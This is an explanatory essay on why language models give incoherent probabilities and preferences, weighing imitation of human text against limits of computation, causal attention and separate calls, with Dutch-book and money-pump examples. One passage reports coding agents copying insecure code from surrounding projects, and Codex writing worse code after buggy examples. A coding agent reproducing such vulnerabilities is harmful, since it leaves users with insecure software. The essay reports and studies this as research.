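# Incoherence imitated from human text versus incoherence caused by a model's own limits

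## What incoherence is and how a language model is trained

A set of answers or choices is incoherent if its members cannot all come from one assignment of probabilities and one stable ordering of preferences. Psychologists have documented incoherence in people since the 1970s, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show it as well. Incoherence in the models has two main candidate explanations. The models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and may reproduce the inconsistencies in it. Or they may lack the computation, memory or architecture that consistent answers require.

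In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions that give a simple example of incoherence. In one version, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another $1,000. In the other, the respondent receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people choose the certain option when the question is about gains and the gamble when it is about losses.

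In both versions, the sure option leaves the respondent $1,500 richer, and the gamble gives an even chance of being $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss has therefore made opposite choices between the same two options. Kahneman and Tversky put the two versions to different groups, so they did not catch individuals contradicting themselves. But most of one group took the sure gain and most of the other gambled on the loss, so unless the groups differed, some people would have done both if asked both questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put such questions to language models. They count the switch as a clear violation of expected utility theory, under which a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes.

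### Incoherent preferences and incoherent beliefs

Coherent preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how such a cycle can be exploited, using the example of a professor who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. The professor prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 per swap can take the professor through three swaps back to the original offer, collect $60, and start again.

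One objection is that a professor who foresaw the whole sequence would take the assistant professorship and refuse the next swap. Gustafsson accepts this and reorders the offers. Call the full, associate and assistant posts A, B and C. The professor holds A, and the dean first offers to end the offers and let the professor keep A for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses again, C. At the last offer, the professor would swap A for C. A professor who foresees this would treat the offer of B as a choice between B and C, and take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A less the fee, and the professor pays the fee. The professor could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

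The gain and loss pair is a cycle with only two members, provided that the two versions offer the same outcomes. A defender of the respondents could deny this because losing $500 is a different experience from failing to win it. Gustafsson responds to such arguments by pointing out that if any difference in description made a new outcome, no sequence of choices could be irrational. Gustafsson instead counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. There seems to be little reason to care whether $1,500 arrived as $1,000 plus $500 or as $2,000 minus $500, so the pair looks like a real cycle, though this conclusion depends on that judgment.

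The simplest coherence requirement for beliefs is that the probability of A and B together may not exceed the probability of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people meet it using a character named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Respondents judged whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85% of respondents in one version still chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance, and that adding feminism makes the description resemble Linda more.

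Philosophers often use a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, to show what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person gives probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. They should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in $1.02 and pays out $1. The term comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who called beliefs that are open to such a book incoherent. Any betting odds that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book, and odds that obey them do not, given some restrictions on the bets.

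The loss may never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and that a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and give the person a sure profit. The example is better read as showing what is wrong with the buyer's prices, which add up to $1.02 for two tickets that are together worth a dollar.

Some incoherence is reasonable. A particular 300-digit number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime, so on a strict reading of the axioms, the probability that it is prime must be 0 or 1. A person who hasn't done the calculation and says 0.5 is incoherent on that reading, but may be responding sensibly to the available evidence. More calculation would remove the incoherence.

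### Error, noise and persistent incoherence

Probabilities are incoherent when they violate the rules of probability theory, which constrain how probabilities relate to one another. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, outside games of chance and random sampling, the theory does not determine the probability of an event. Someone can therefore be coherent but badly wrong, for example by giving probability 0.99 to the Earth being flat and 0.01 to its not being flat, since the two add up to 1.

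Incoherent answers cannot all be right. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, and their median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth position, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. We can see this conflict without counting any words, but we would need a count to find out which estimate is further off.

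Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this difference to test seven language models. Each model received a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source. Potash then asked for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. Each question was asked in a separate call, with none of the other answers in context. If a model gives 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.9 for the claim if it was and 0.3 if it was not, coherence requires a probability of 0.72 for the claim (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a direct answer of 0.6 would be incoherent whether or not the claim was true.

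Potash's items also had exact correct answers, so incoherence could be compared with error. Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

A gap of this kind can be noise or persistent incoherence. Noise is variation in the model's answers from one attempt or wording to the next. It makes the gap positive on some occasions and negative on others, so it averages out over repeated samples or rewordings. Persistent incoherence is the contradiction that remains after averaging.

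To separate them, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. For each item, Potash averaged the gap over the wordings and squared that average. Potash then took the mean of these squares over all items and subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, because averaging three noisy answers leaves a third of the noise variance. The square root of the remainder is the size of the persistent part.

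GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash illustrate why the correction is useful. Both had an average gap of 0.26 on the log-odds scale, which is about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with a 95% interval that reaches zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. These figures suggest that averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that the two models differ is weaker than the evidence that Gemini has persistent incoherence. The three wordings were also close to synonyms ("How likely is it that" against "Estimate the probability that"), so a contradiction that persists across them might disappear with more thorough rephrasing.

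### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, and repeatedly adjust its internal numerical settings so that it gives more probability to the token that actually followed. OpenAI drew the training text for GPT-3, released in 2020, from a collection of more than 400 billion tokens. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) compares this with a person talking without a break for over 5,000 years. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

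Base models are awkward to use, so developers train them further after pretraining. This post-training uses examples of instructions with good responses, people's ratings of the model's answers, and problems with checkable answers. Training on ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer.

Training compute is the computation developers use to make a model, and it grows with the model's size and the amount of data. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses to produce an answer. A user or developer can raise it by having the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or by drawing several answers and combining them. Models differ widely in how much they use. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900.

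Incoherence can enter at any of these stages. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces the cognitive biases of language models to the pretraining text, the architecture, and training on feedback from biased raters. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational judgment, and many such biases produce incoherent answers, so a similar division works for incoherence. Imitated incoherence appears because the human text the model learned to predict contains it. Limit-caused incoherence would appear whatever the text contained, because the model's size, architecture, training or computation per answer is insufficient. This category is wider than the survey's architectural one. A reward-induced bias is one that post-training added because the examples, raters or reward favoured it.

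### The resource-rational account and the forecast

Human biases look more reasonable when we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best mental strategy as the one whose result has the highest expected value after subtracting the expected time and mental effort of reaching it. Such a strategy is called resource-rational, and it will often break a rule of ideal rationality. One example is anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers a series of small adjustments. *Pause before action* describes the person as more likely to accept an adjustment the more probable the new value is and the less probable the current one. With enough steps, the estimates converge on the answer that Bayesian probability theory prescribes. But each step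 takes time, so it is resource-rational to stop early, which leaves the estimate too close to the anchor. Lieder and Griffiths review similar explanations for risk aversion, neglect of base rates and many other biases.

Researchers dispute how far this is true of people. In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that people drive drunk and die taking selfies, which is hard to describe as a sensible way to save effort. They also noted that memory tricks let ordinary people far exceed their usual limits, so the brain's hardware alone cannot set those limits. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. There is some evidence that effort matters, at least for the Linda problem. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness and colleagues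 found that respondents with a mild incentive to answer correctly made significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman's respondents had, and that those who could consult one another made far fewer. This fits the idea that more thinking reduces the bias, although a group also does better if just one member happens to know the rule.

Davis and Marcus object mainly to the claim that people strike the best possible balance between effort and accuracy. A forecast about machines needs only the weaker claim that biases result from too little computation and shrink when there is more. The rest of the reasoning comes from Griffiths, who notes that a human being has one brain of fixed capacity, less than a million hours of experience to learn from, and no way to copy what another brain has learned. AI systems need not share any of these limits, and Griffiths suggests that systems without them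 may lack traits that we associate with human intelligence. For example, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need about 50 moves and rely on memorized routines and intermediate goals, while a computer with a large enough table of solutions never needs more than 20 moves and does not need such goals.

Griffiths does not say that incoherence is one of the traits that would disappear, but it is natural to infer that it is, and so to predict that AI systems with more computation will be more coherent.

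Whether to expect more computation to make language models more coherent depends on what causes their incoherence. Suppose a model takes the sure $500 in the version about gains and the gamble in the version about losses. These answers could have either of two causes, and the answers alone would not show which. The model may have had too little computation to work out that the outcomes are the same, in which case the resource-rational account gives some reason to expect a larger or longer-reasoning model to do better. Or it may have learned from human text that people answer this way, in which case a shortage of computation was not the cause.

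## How predicting human text reproduces human inconsistency

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what writers wrote, whether or not it was correct, so predicting better does not by itself remove human mistakes.

### The best possible predictor

The loss is the number that pretraining reduces. If a model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is log(1/q), which is zero when q is 1 and grows as q falls. Suppose that human writers continue a certain passage with token w a share p(w) of the time, and that the model gives w the probability q(w). The average loss after that passage splits into two parts:

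average loss = Σ p(w) log(1/q(w)) = Σ p(w) log(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The first part of the loss is the entropy of the human continuations, which measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by giving every continuation the probability that human writers give it, including continuations that contain mistakes.

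Suppose the training text contained many records of people answering the Linda problem, and 85% of them chose the feminist bank teller. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.85 has an average loss of 0.61 bits, which is the entropy of the answers and the lowest average loss possible. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 5.65 bits. Pretraining on these records would therefore make the second model worse at the problem.

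A perfect predictor of human text would get the Linda problem right or wrong depending on the preceding text, because people answering a psychologist's questionnaire usually get it wrong and people writing a probability textbook get it right. If 85% of people make the mistake in a given context, sampling from the predictor's probabilities would reproduce it 85% of the time, while always taking the most probable answer would reproduce it every time. Post-training changes these probabilities and can add raters' biases.

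No real model reaches the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats an exact match with the data as requiring infinite data, model size and compute. Incoherence caused by a model's limits is part of the remaining divergence, but a model can also diverge from human text by being more coherent than the writers, as the accurate model in the Linda example does. The loss combines this divergence with entropy, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding how much of the loss on a word is entropy requires asking people what they would have written.

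Human inconsistency can enter a model's predictions in three ways. Many writers may make the same mistake, individually coherent writers may disagree with one another, or an author may describe inconsistent behaviour that they do not share.

### Mistakes that many writers share

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) looked for false statements that models copy from human text. Models should copy incoherence in a similar way, and the paper's two causes of false answers closely resemble the two causes of incoherence. A model may give a false answer because it hasn't learned its training text well enough, which is how Lin and colleagues explain GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). It may also give a false answer because that answer is likely in the training text, which they call an imitative falsehood. They expected larger models to make fewer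 arithmetic mistakes but more imitative falsehoods.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of them. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a set of 250. The largest models generally did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

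Lin and colleagues had discarded some questions because GPT-3 consistently got them right, so the low score partly reflects their choice of questions. The trend with size is harder to explain that way, since it also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not used to choose the questions. They also turned questions into ordinary trivia by editing one to three words, and larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference. So the misconceptions, rather than odd phrasing, seem to have caused most of the false answers.

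The trend did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a follow-up from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. Larger base models also seem to do better than smaller ones, and post-training improves scores further. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the question. But models' scores on a new version without this flaw correlate very highly with their old scores, so the shortcut probably does not explain the improvement.

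The improvement in base models is surprising because they are trained only to predict text. It is compatible with the loss calculation, which concerns what writers say in a particular context. Larger models may be better at recognising that a list of direct factual questions usually comes with correct answers. Contamination is also possible, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021. Either way, a larger model will not necessarily repeat a mistake just because it is common in human text.

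*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows the influence of context more directly. The researchers gave 158 short programming problems to Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Before each problem they placed three solved examples, which were either all correct or all contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even though its results after the correct ones showed that it could do better. The gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

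*Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as unwanted imitation. Bugs in human code tend to come with more bugs, so a model can match its training data better by predicting another bug after seeing some. After buggy examples, larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but their advantage was smaller than after clean prompts. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely to matter much whether the buggy examples were unfamiliar to Codex, because the public code it learned from contains many similar mistakes.

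Models also reproduce particular bugs. For *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 real bugs from Java projects and had seven models continue the code from just before the faulty line. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. The models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones (149 and 151 on average). A project's public history often contains both the faulty line and its correction. If the two were equally common in the training text, which Guo and colleagues did not check, the loss calculation would lead us to expect a roughly even split.

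Recent coding agents still follow bad examples. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had five agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%, and the drop was at least 25 points for every agent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

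When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure solutions, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time. We would expect this if they had been copying, but it is less clear that pretraining caused the copying. Programmers usually want new code to match the project around it, so post-training may have taught the agents to do this.

### Coherent writers who disagree

A model can also learn incoherent answers from writers who are all coherent. Suppose the training text comes equally from three writers who rank three options as follows:

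| Writer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose writer 1 ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, writer 2 ranks them B, C, A, and writer 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three writers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A perfect predictor that cannot tell which of them is writing gives each of these preferences a probability of two thirds. If it always returns the most probable answer, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle, even though each writer's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

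This cycle is persistent incoherence, because more sampling leaves the majorities at two thirds. Sampling one answer to each question in separate conversations would produce a cycle a third of the time. Within a single conversation, a perfect predictor that treated all the answers as coming from the same writer would never complete a cycle. Once the conversation contains answers ranking A above B and B above C, only writer 1 fits, and writer 1 prefers A to C.

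Probabilities behave differently from rankings. If every writer's probabilities obey the rules of probability, their average does too, as long as each writer's weight is the same on every question. Suppose one writer gives 0.10 to Linda being a bank teller and 0.05 to her being a feminist bank teller, while another gives 0.60 and 0.40. A model that samples one of these writers for each question may answer 0.10 to the first and 0.40 to the second, which is incoherent. But its average answers, 0.35 and 0.225, are coherent, so the disagreement between writers adds only noise in this case.

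The mix of writers determines how often their disagreement produces cycles. Three options can be ranked in six ways. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of these rankings give a cycle. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions about how rankings arise, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Real writers often agree, so cycles in human text are probably rarer than these results suggest.

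*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this pattern in seven models. The models compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

If a model's choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, they would follow a rule. Whenever the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The three writers' choices break this rule, because A beats B and B beats C two thirds of the time but A beats C only one third of the time. The models also broke it in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still broke it when Chawla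 and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several rankings to each model's choices, and it often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They suggest that the rankings reflect the many writers and raters behind a model, which explains some of their results better than others. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for the populations of US cities. Writers surely don't hold five competing views on that subject, so patchy knowledge seems a more likely cause. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture came down to one ranking even though the choices still broke the rule, so something other than a mixture must have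 been responsible. The study is good evidence that much of the models' incoherence is more than noise, but weaker evidence that disagreement between writers caused it.

### Behaviour that the text only describes

A model might learn a reasoning error from text that describes the error without making it. For example, a model trained on a psychology paper about how most people get the Linda problem wrong might repeat the wrong answer reported there. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B for this kind of copying by putting descriptions of human behaviour in the prompt.

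The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In the prompt, the currencies were objectively equal in value, but people preferred one of them, choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example. The model then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, so it was always worth 10 units. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. When it was 10, so that following the human preference lost no value, the model followed it in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, the model still did so in 17% of runs.

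Copying other people's preferences can be reasonable, since they may know something about the currency that the prompt leaves out. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore added a condition in which the choices described reveal no such preference. The prompt said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models still favoured Tenits, and GPT-4o stated in every run that people preferred them. The effect was similar in size to that in the first condition (0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 or 0.82, since the paper reports the first condition's figure inconsistently). However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which may have encouraged the models to look for a preference.

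The next experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The models read about a fictitious study in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version, the participants were loss averse and 75% rejected a bet of $6 against $6, while in the other they were gain seeking and 65% accepted it. The description gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. The models then faced the same bets.

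Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised each model's choices in a coefficient that is 1 if losses and gains count equally and higher if losses count more. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 for a possible gain of $6, but rejects a loss of $5, gets the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. After reading about loss-averse people, Qwen averaged 1.74 with either sample size. After reading about gain-seeking people, it averaged 0.94 with the large sample and 0.93 with the small one. GPT-4o averaged 1.26 and 1.22 with the two sample sizes after reading about loss-averse people, and 1.07 with both after reading about gain-seeking people.

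Yechiam and Tarabeih take the models' indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying. This seems too harsh, at least for the even bet. If 75% of 43 people reject it, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 88%, so even a sample this small is decent evidence that most people would reject it. It is odder that the models treated a report of other people's choices as a guide to their own.

In the last experiment, the prompt contained the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses of loss aversion, which put the human coefficient at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's own coefficient was 1.79 with the highest-estimate abstract and 1.04 with the lowest, while Qwen's was 1.17 and 1.05. With the full papers in the prompt, GPT-4o's coefficients were 1.52 and 1.08. The prompt also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so part of this effect may come from the models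 following that instruction.

All of these experiments changed the prompt, not the training data. They show that a trained model can turn a description of a bias into biased choices, but not that models acquire biases by reading such descriptions in pretraining. One result is evidence against this second claim. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included a lot of writing about loss aversion, yet with no paper in the prompt its coefficient was only 1.09, and Qwen was slightly gain seeking. Post-training may have removed a stronger bias, but the experiments provide no evidence that there was one.

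### Predictors and imitators

A model trained on human text can be more coherent than the people who wrote it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A writer can produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the numbers that follow it. A model is also trained to predict in moments what an author took hours to write, and to predict news reports of events that no one could have foreseen.

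Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and can act them out without being prone to them herself. Likewise, a model that gives the common wrong answer to the Linda problem may be able to work out the correct one. If so, its answer is a poor guide to its ability, and a different prompt or some post-training might be enough to change it.

One commenter on the essay objected that real predictors have limited resources. The simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to run the same process that produced them, while their random errors may take too many resources to predict at all. Unlike the actress, a model that works this way would have the bias in its own reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the essay only to rebut the idea that imitating people cannot make an AI system smarter than they are. The commenter agreed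 that this idea is wrong. The exchange did not settle how a particular model produces a particular mistake, and the answer probably varies from one mistake to another.

### Human text and human choices

The loss calculation is about human text, which may be more coherent than human choices. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that harmful biases are inevitable in a system whose quality is defined by its closeness to human text. Resnik is mainly concerned with social biases, such as stereotypes about nurses, but one could make the same argument about incoherence. It would imply that a good model accurately represents human irrationality.

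*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles. Five models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human decisions. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. More capable models tended to overestimate people's rationality by more. The correlation between predictions and the rule was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B and 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to those of the human participants.

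One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that editing removes mistakes from books, articles and blog posts, so the training text makes people look more rational than they are. People also overestimate how rational others are. In another task, models and people judged how strongly someone's choice among sets of sweets showed that they liked a particular sweet. People make such judgments as if others chose rationally, and GPT-4o's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.97. A model could therefore match how people think about one another and still be wrong about how they behave.

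These results do not measure how much incoherence the training text contains, because someone who always avoids risk departs from expected value but can still be coherent. The models had also been post-trained, which may have taught them to calculate expected values whenever they reason about a gamble. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rule, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. Neither pattern looks like a faithful copy of human choices, which are much closer to the rule and take the probabilities into account.

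## How a model's own limits produce inconsistency

A model trained on perfectly coherent text could still contradict itself. It uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, processes text in one direction, often answers related questions in separate calls, and learns imperfectly from finite data. Each of these limits can make its answers inconsistent.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

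Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers, however hard the question is. If a model has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation in one pass through the stack.

This can cause contradictions when one answer follows from others. Suppose a model correctly names the director of a film and, when asked separately, the director's birthplace. If a user then asks where the film's director was born, the model must identify the director and recall the birthplace before it starts to answer. If it fails and guesses a different city, its three answers cannot all be true. Song and colleagues describe systematic failures on such two-step questions, and performance gets worse as the number of steps grows. Models do better when they write out the intermediate steps, because each new token brings another pass through the layers and the written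 steps serve as a memory.

A lack of computation does not explain every failure of this kind. Models often get the first digit of a large product right and the last digit wrong, even though the last digit takes far less computation because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. One explanation in the survey is that models rely on rules of thumb instead of carrying out the multiplication.

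### Left-to-right processing

When a typical language model processes a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones, a restriction called causal masking. If a prompt describes three job candidates, Ann, Bob and Cal, in that order, the model processes Ann's description without any information about the other two, but it can use both earlier descriptions when it processes Cal's. Reversing the order changes these calculations and may change which candidate the model picks.

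Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that causal masking makes some biases mathematically unavoidable. Their proofs concern attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens, giving each a weight. They make three assumptions:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one.
2. No token attends to a later one.
3. The output depends on both the content of the tokens and their positions.

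The paper first tries to prove that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. This is true if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, but it does not follow from its assumptions. In a text of three tokens, the second and third could both attend only to the second, which would then receive more attention than the first.

Their first theorem is that every such model has some input whose output probabilities change when its tokens are reordered. This barely goes beyond the third assumption. Sensitivity to order is also harmless in itself, because a model that ignored order could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It would be worrying if order affected answers when it should be irrelevant, or if the first item always had an advantage, but the theorem proves neither.

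According to the second theorem, which is about anchoring, an answer must carry some information about an irrelevant number that comes before the question. The proof assumes that the question's tokens attend to the number, and it does not rule out that later layers discard the information those tokens pick up. Wu and colleagues estimate that this information is at least 3.2 nats for a typical model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But each question in their experiment had two possible anchors, and a choice between two values can carry at most 0.69 nats.

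The third theorem gives the number of runs needed to remove order effects by averaging the model's answers over every possible order. For ten items, an exact average takes about 3.6 million runs, one for each order, but 2,500 runs on randomly sampled orders are enough to bring the expected error down to 0.01 or less. A program could avoid these extra runs by sorting the items alphabetically before the model reads them. The model would then see the same prompt whatever order the user chose, although the item that came first in the alphabet might still have an advantage.

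The assumptions still hold when a model generates reasoning tokens or the prompt is repeated, because the model still processes tokens from left to right. But both can reduce the effect of order. In a second copy of the prompt, every token can draw on the whole first copy, so the model can process Ann's description with Bob's and Cal's available. A reasoning model can also list the candidates in a new order and compare the results. The first theorem sets no minimum size for the effect, so it allows an effect close to zero.

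Wu and colleagues also measured anchoring in 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They report rates for six of the models, ranging from 38% to 51%, and the effect weakened as the anchor moved later in an eight-sentence passage. In an experiment with 289 people, anchoring was also stronger when the anchor came before the background information. They report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range they had predicted, but their group averages and spreads imply about 0.79. Because people show a similar order effect, the models' anchoring could come from causal masking or from human text.

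### Separate calls with no shared memory

Developers often split a task between several calls to a model, or between several models, and combine the answers. Each answer may be reasonable on its own, but nothing ensures that the answers are consistent if no call has access to the others' answers.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example about the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026. Four model calls each estimated the probability that the company would come from one category: infrastructure, model labs, applications, or anything else. Exactly one category had to be right, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Someone betting at those probabilities would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome.

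Kotawala then tested four mid-sized models on sets of related questions. Kotawala first adjusted each model's answers to a set to make them coherent, then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets whose probabilities had to add up to 1, and in 66% of the sets that paired a statement with its denial. Much of this incoherence came from differences between the models' answers. When all the answers came from four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance from coherence was between 22% and 60% of what it had been with the four models, depending on the type of question. Some of the remaining incoherence must be chance variation between runs, although contradictions also occurred when Kotawala turned off random sampling.

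For 20 sets, Kotawala gave each model the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' earlier answers. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.52 to 0.30, but no set became fully coherent. One likely reason is that each model was adjusting to the others' earlier answers while those answers were also changing.

### The argument that language models can always be Dutch-booked

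The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that separate answers will conflict however much computation goes into the model. The argument has five premises:

1. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. It answers by giving the most probable continuation or by sampling from these probabilities.
3. In an ideally rational model, the probabilities for different questions fit together according to what the questions mean. For example, "yes" is as probable an answer to "Is A true?" as "no" is to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
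4. The model is uncertain about which probability or preference to state.
5. Each question comes in a separate conversation.

Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that the model divides its confidence between three views about how likely they are:

| View | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

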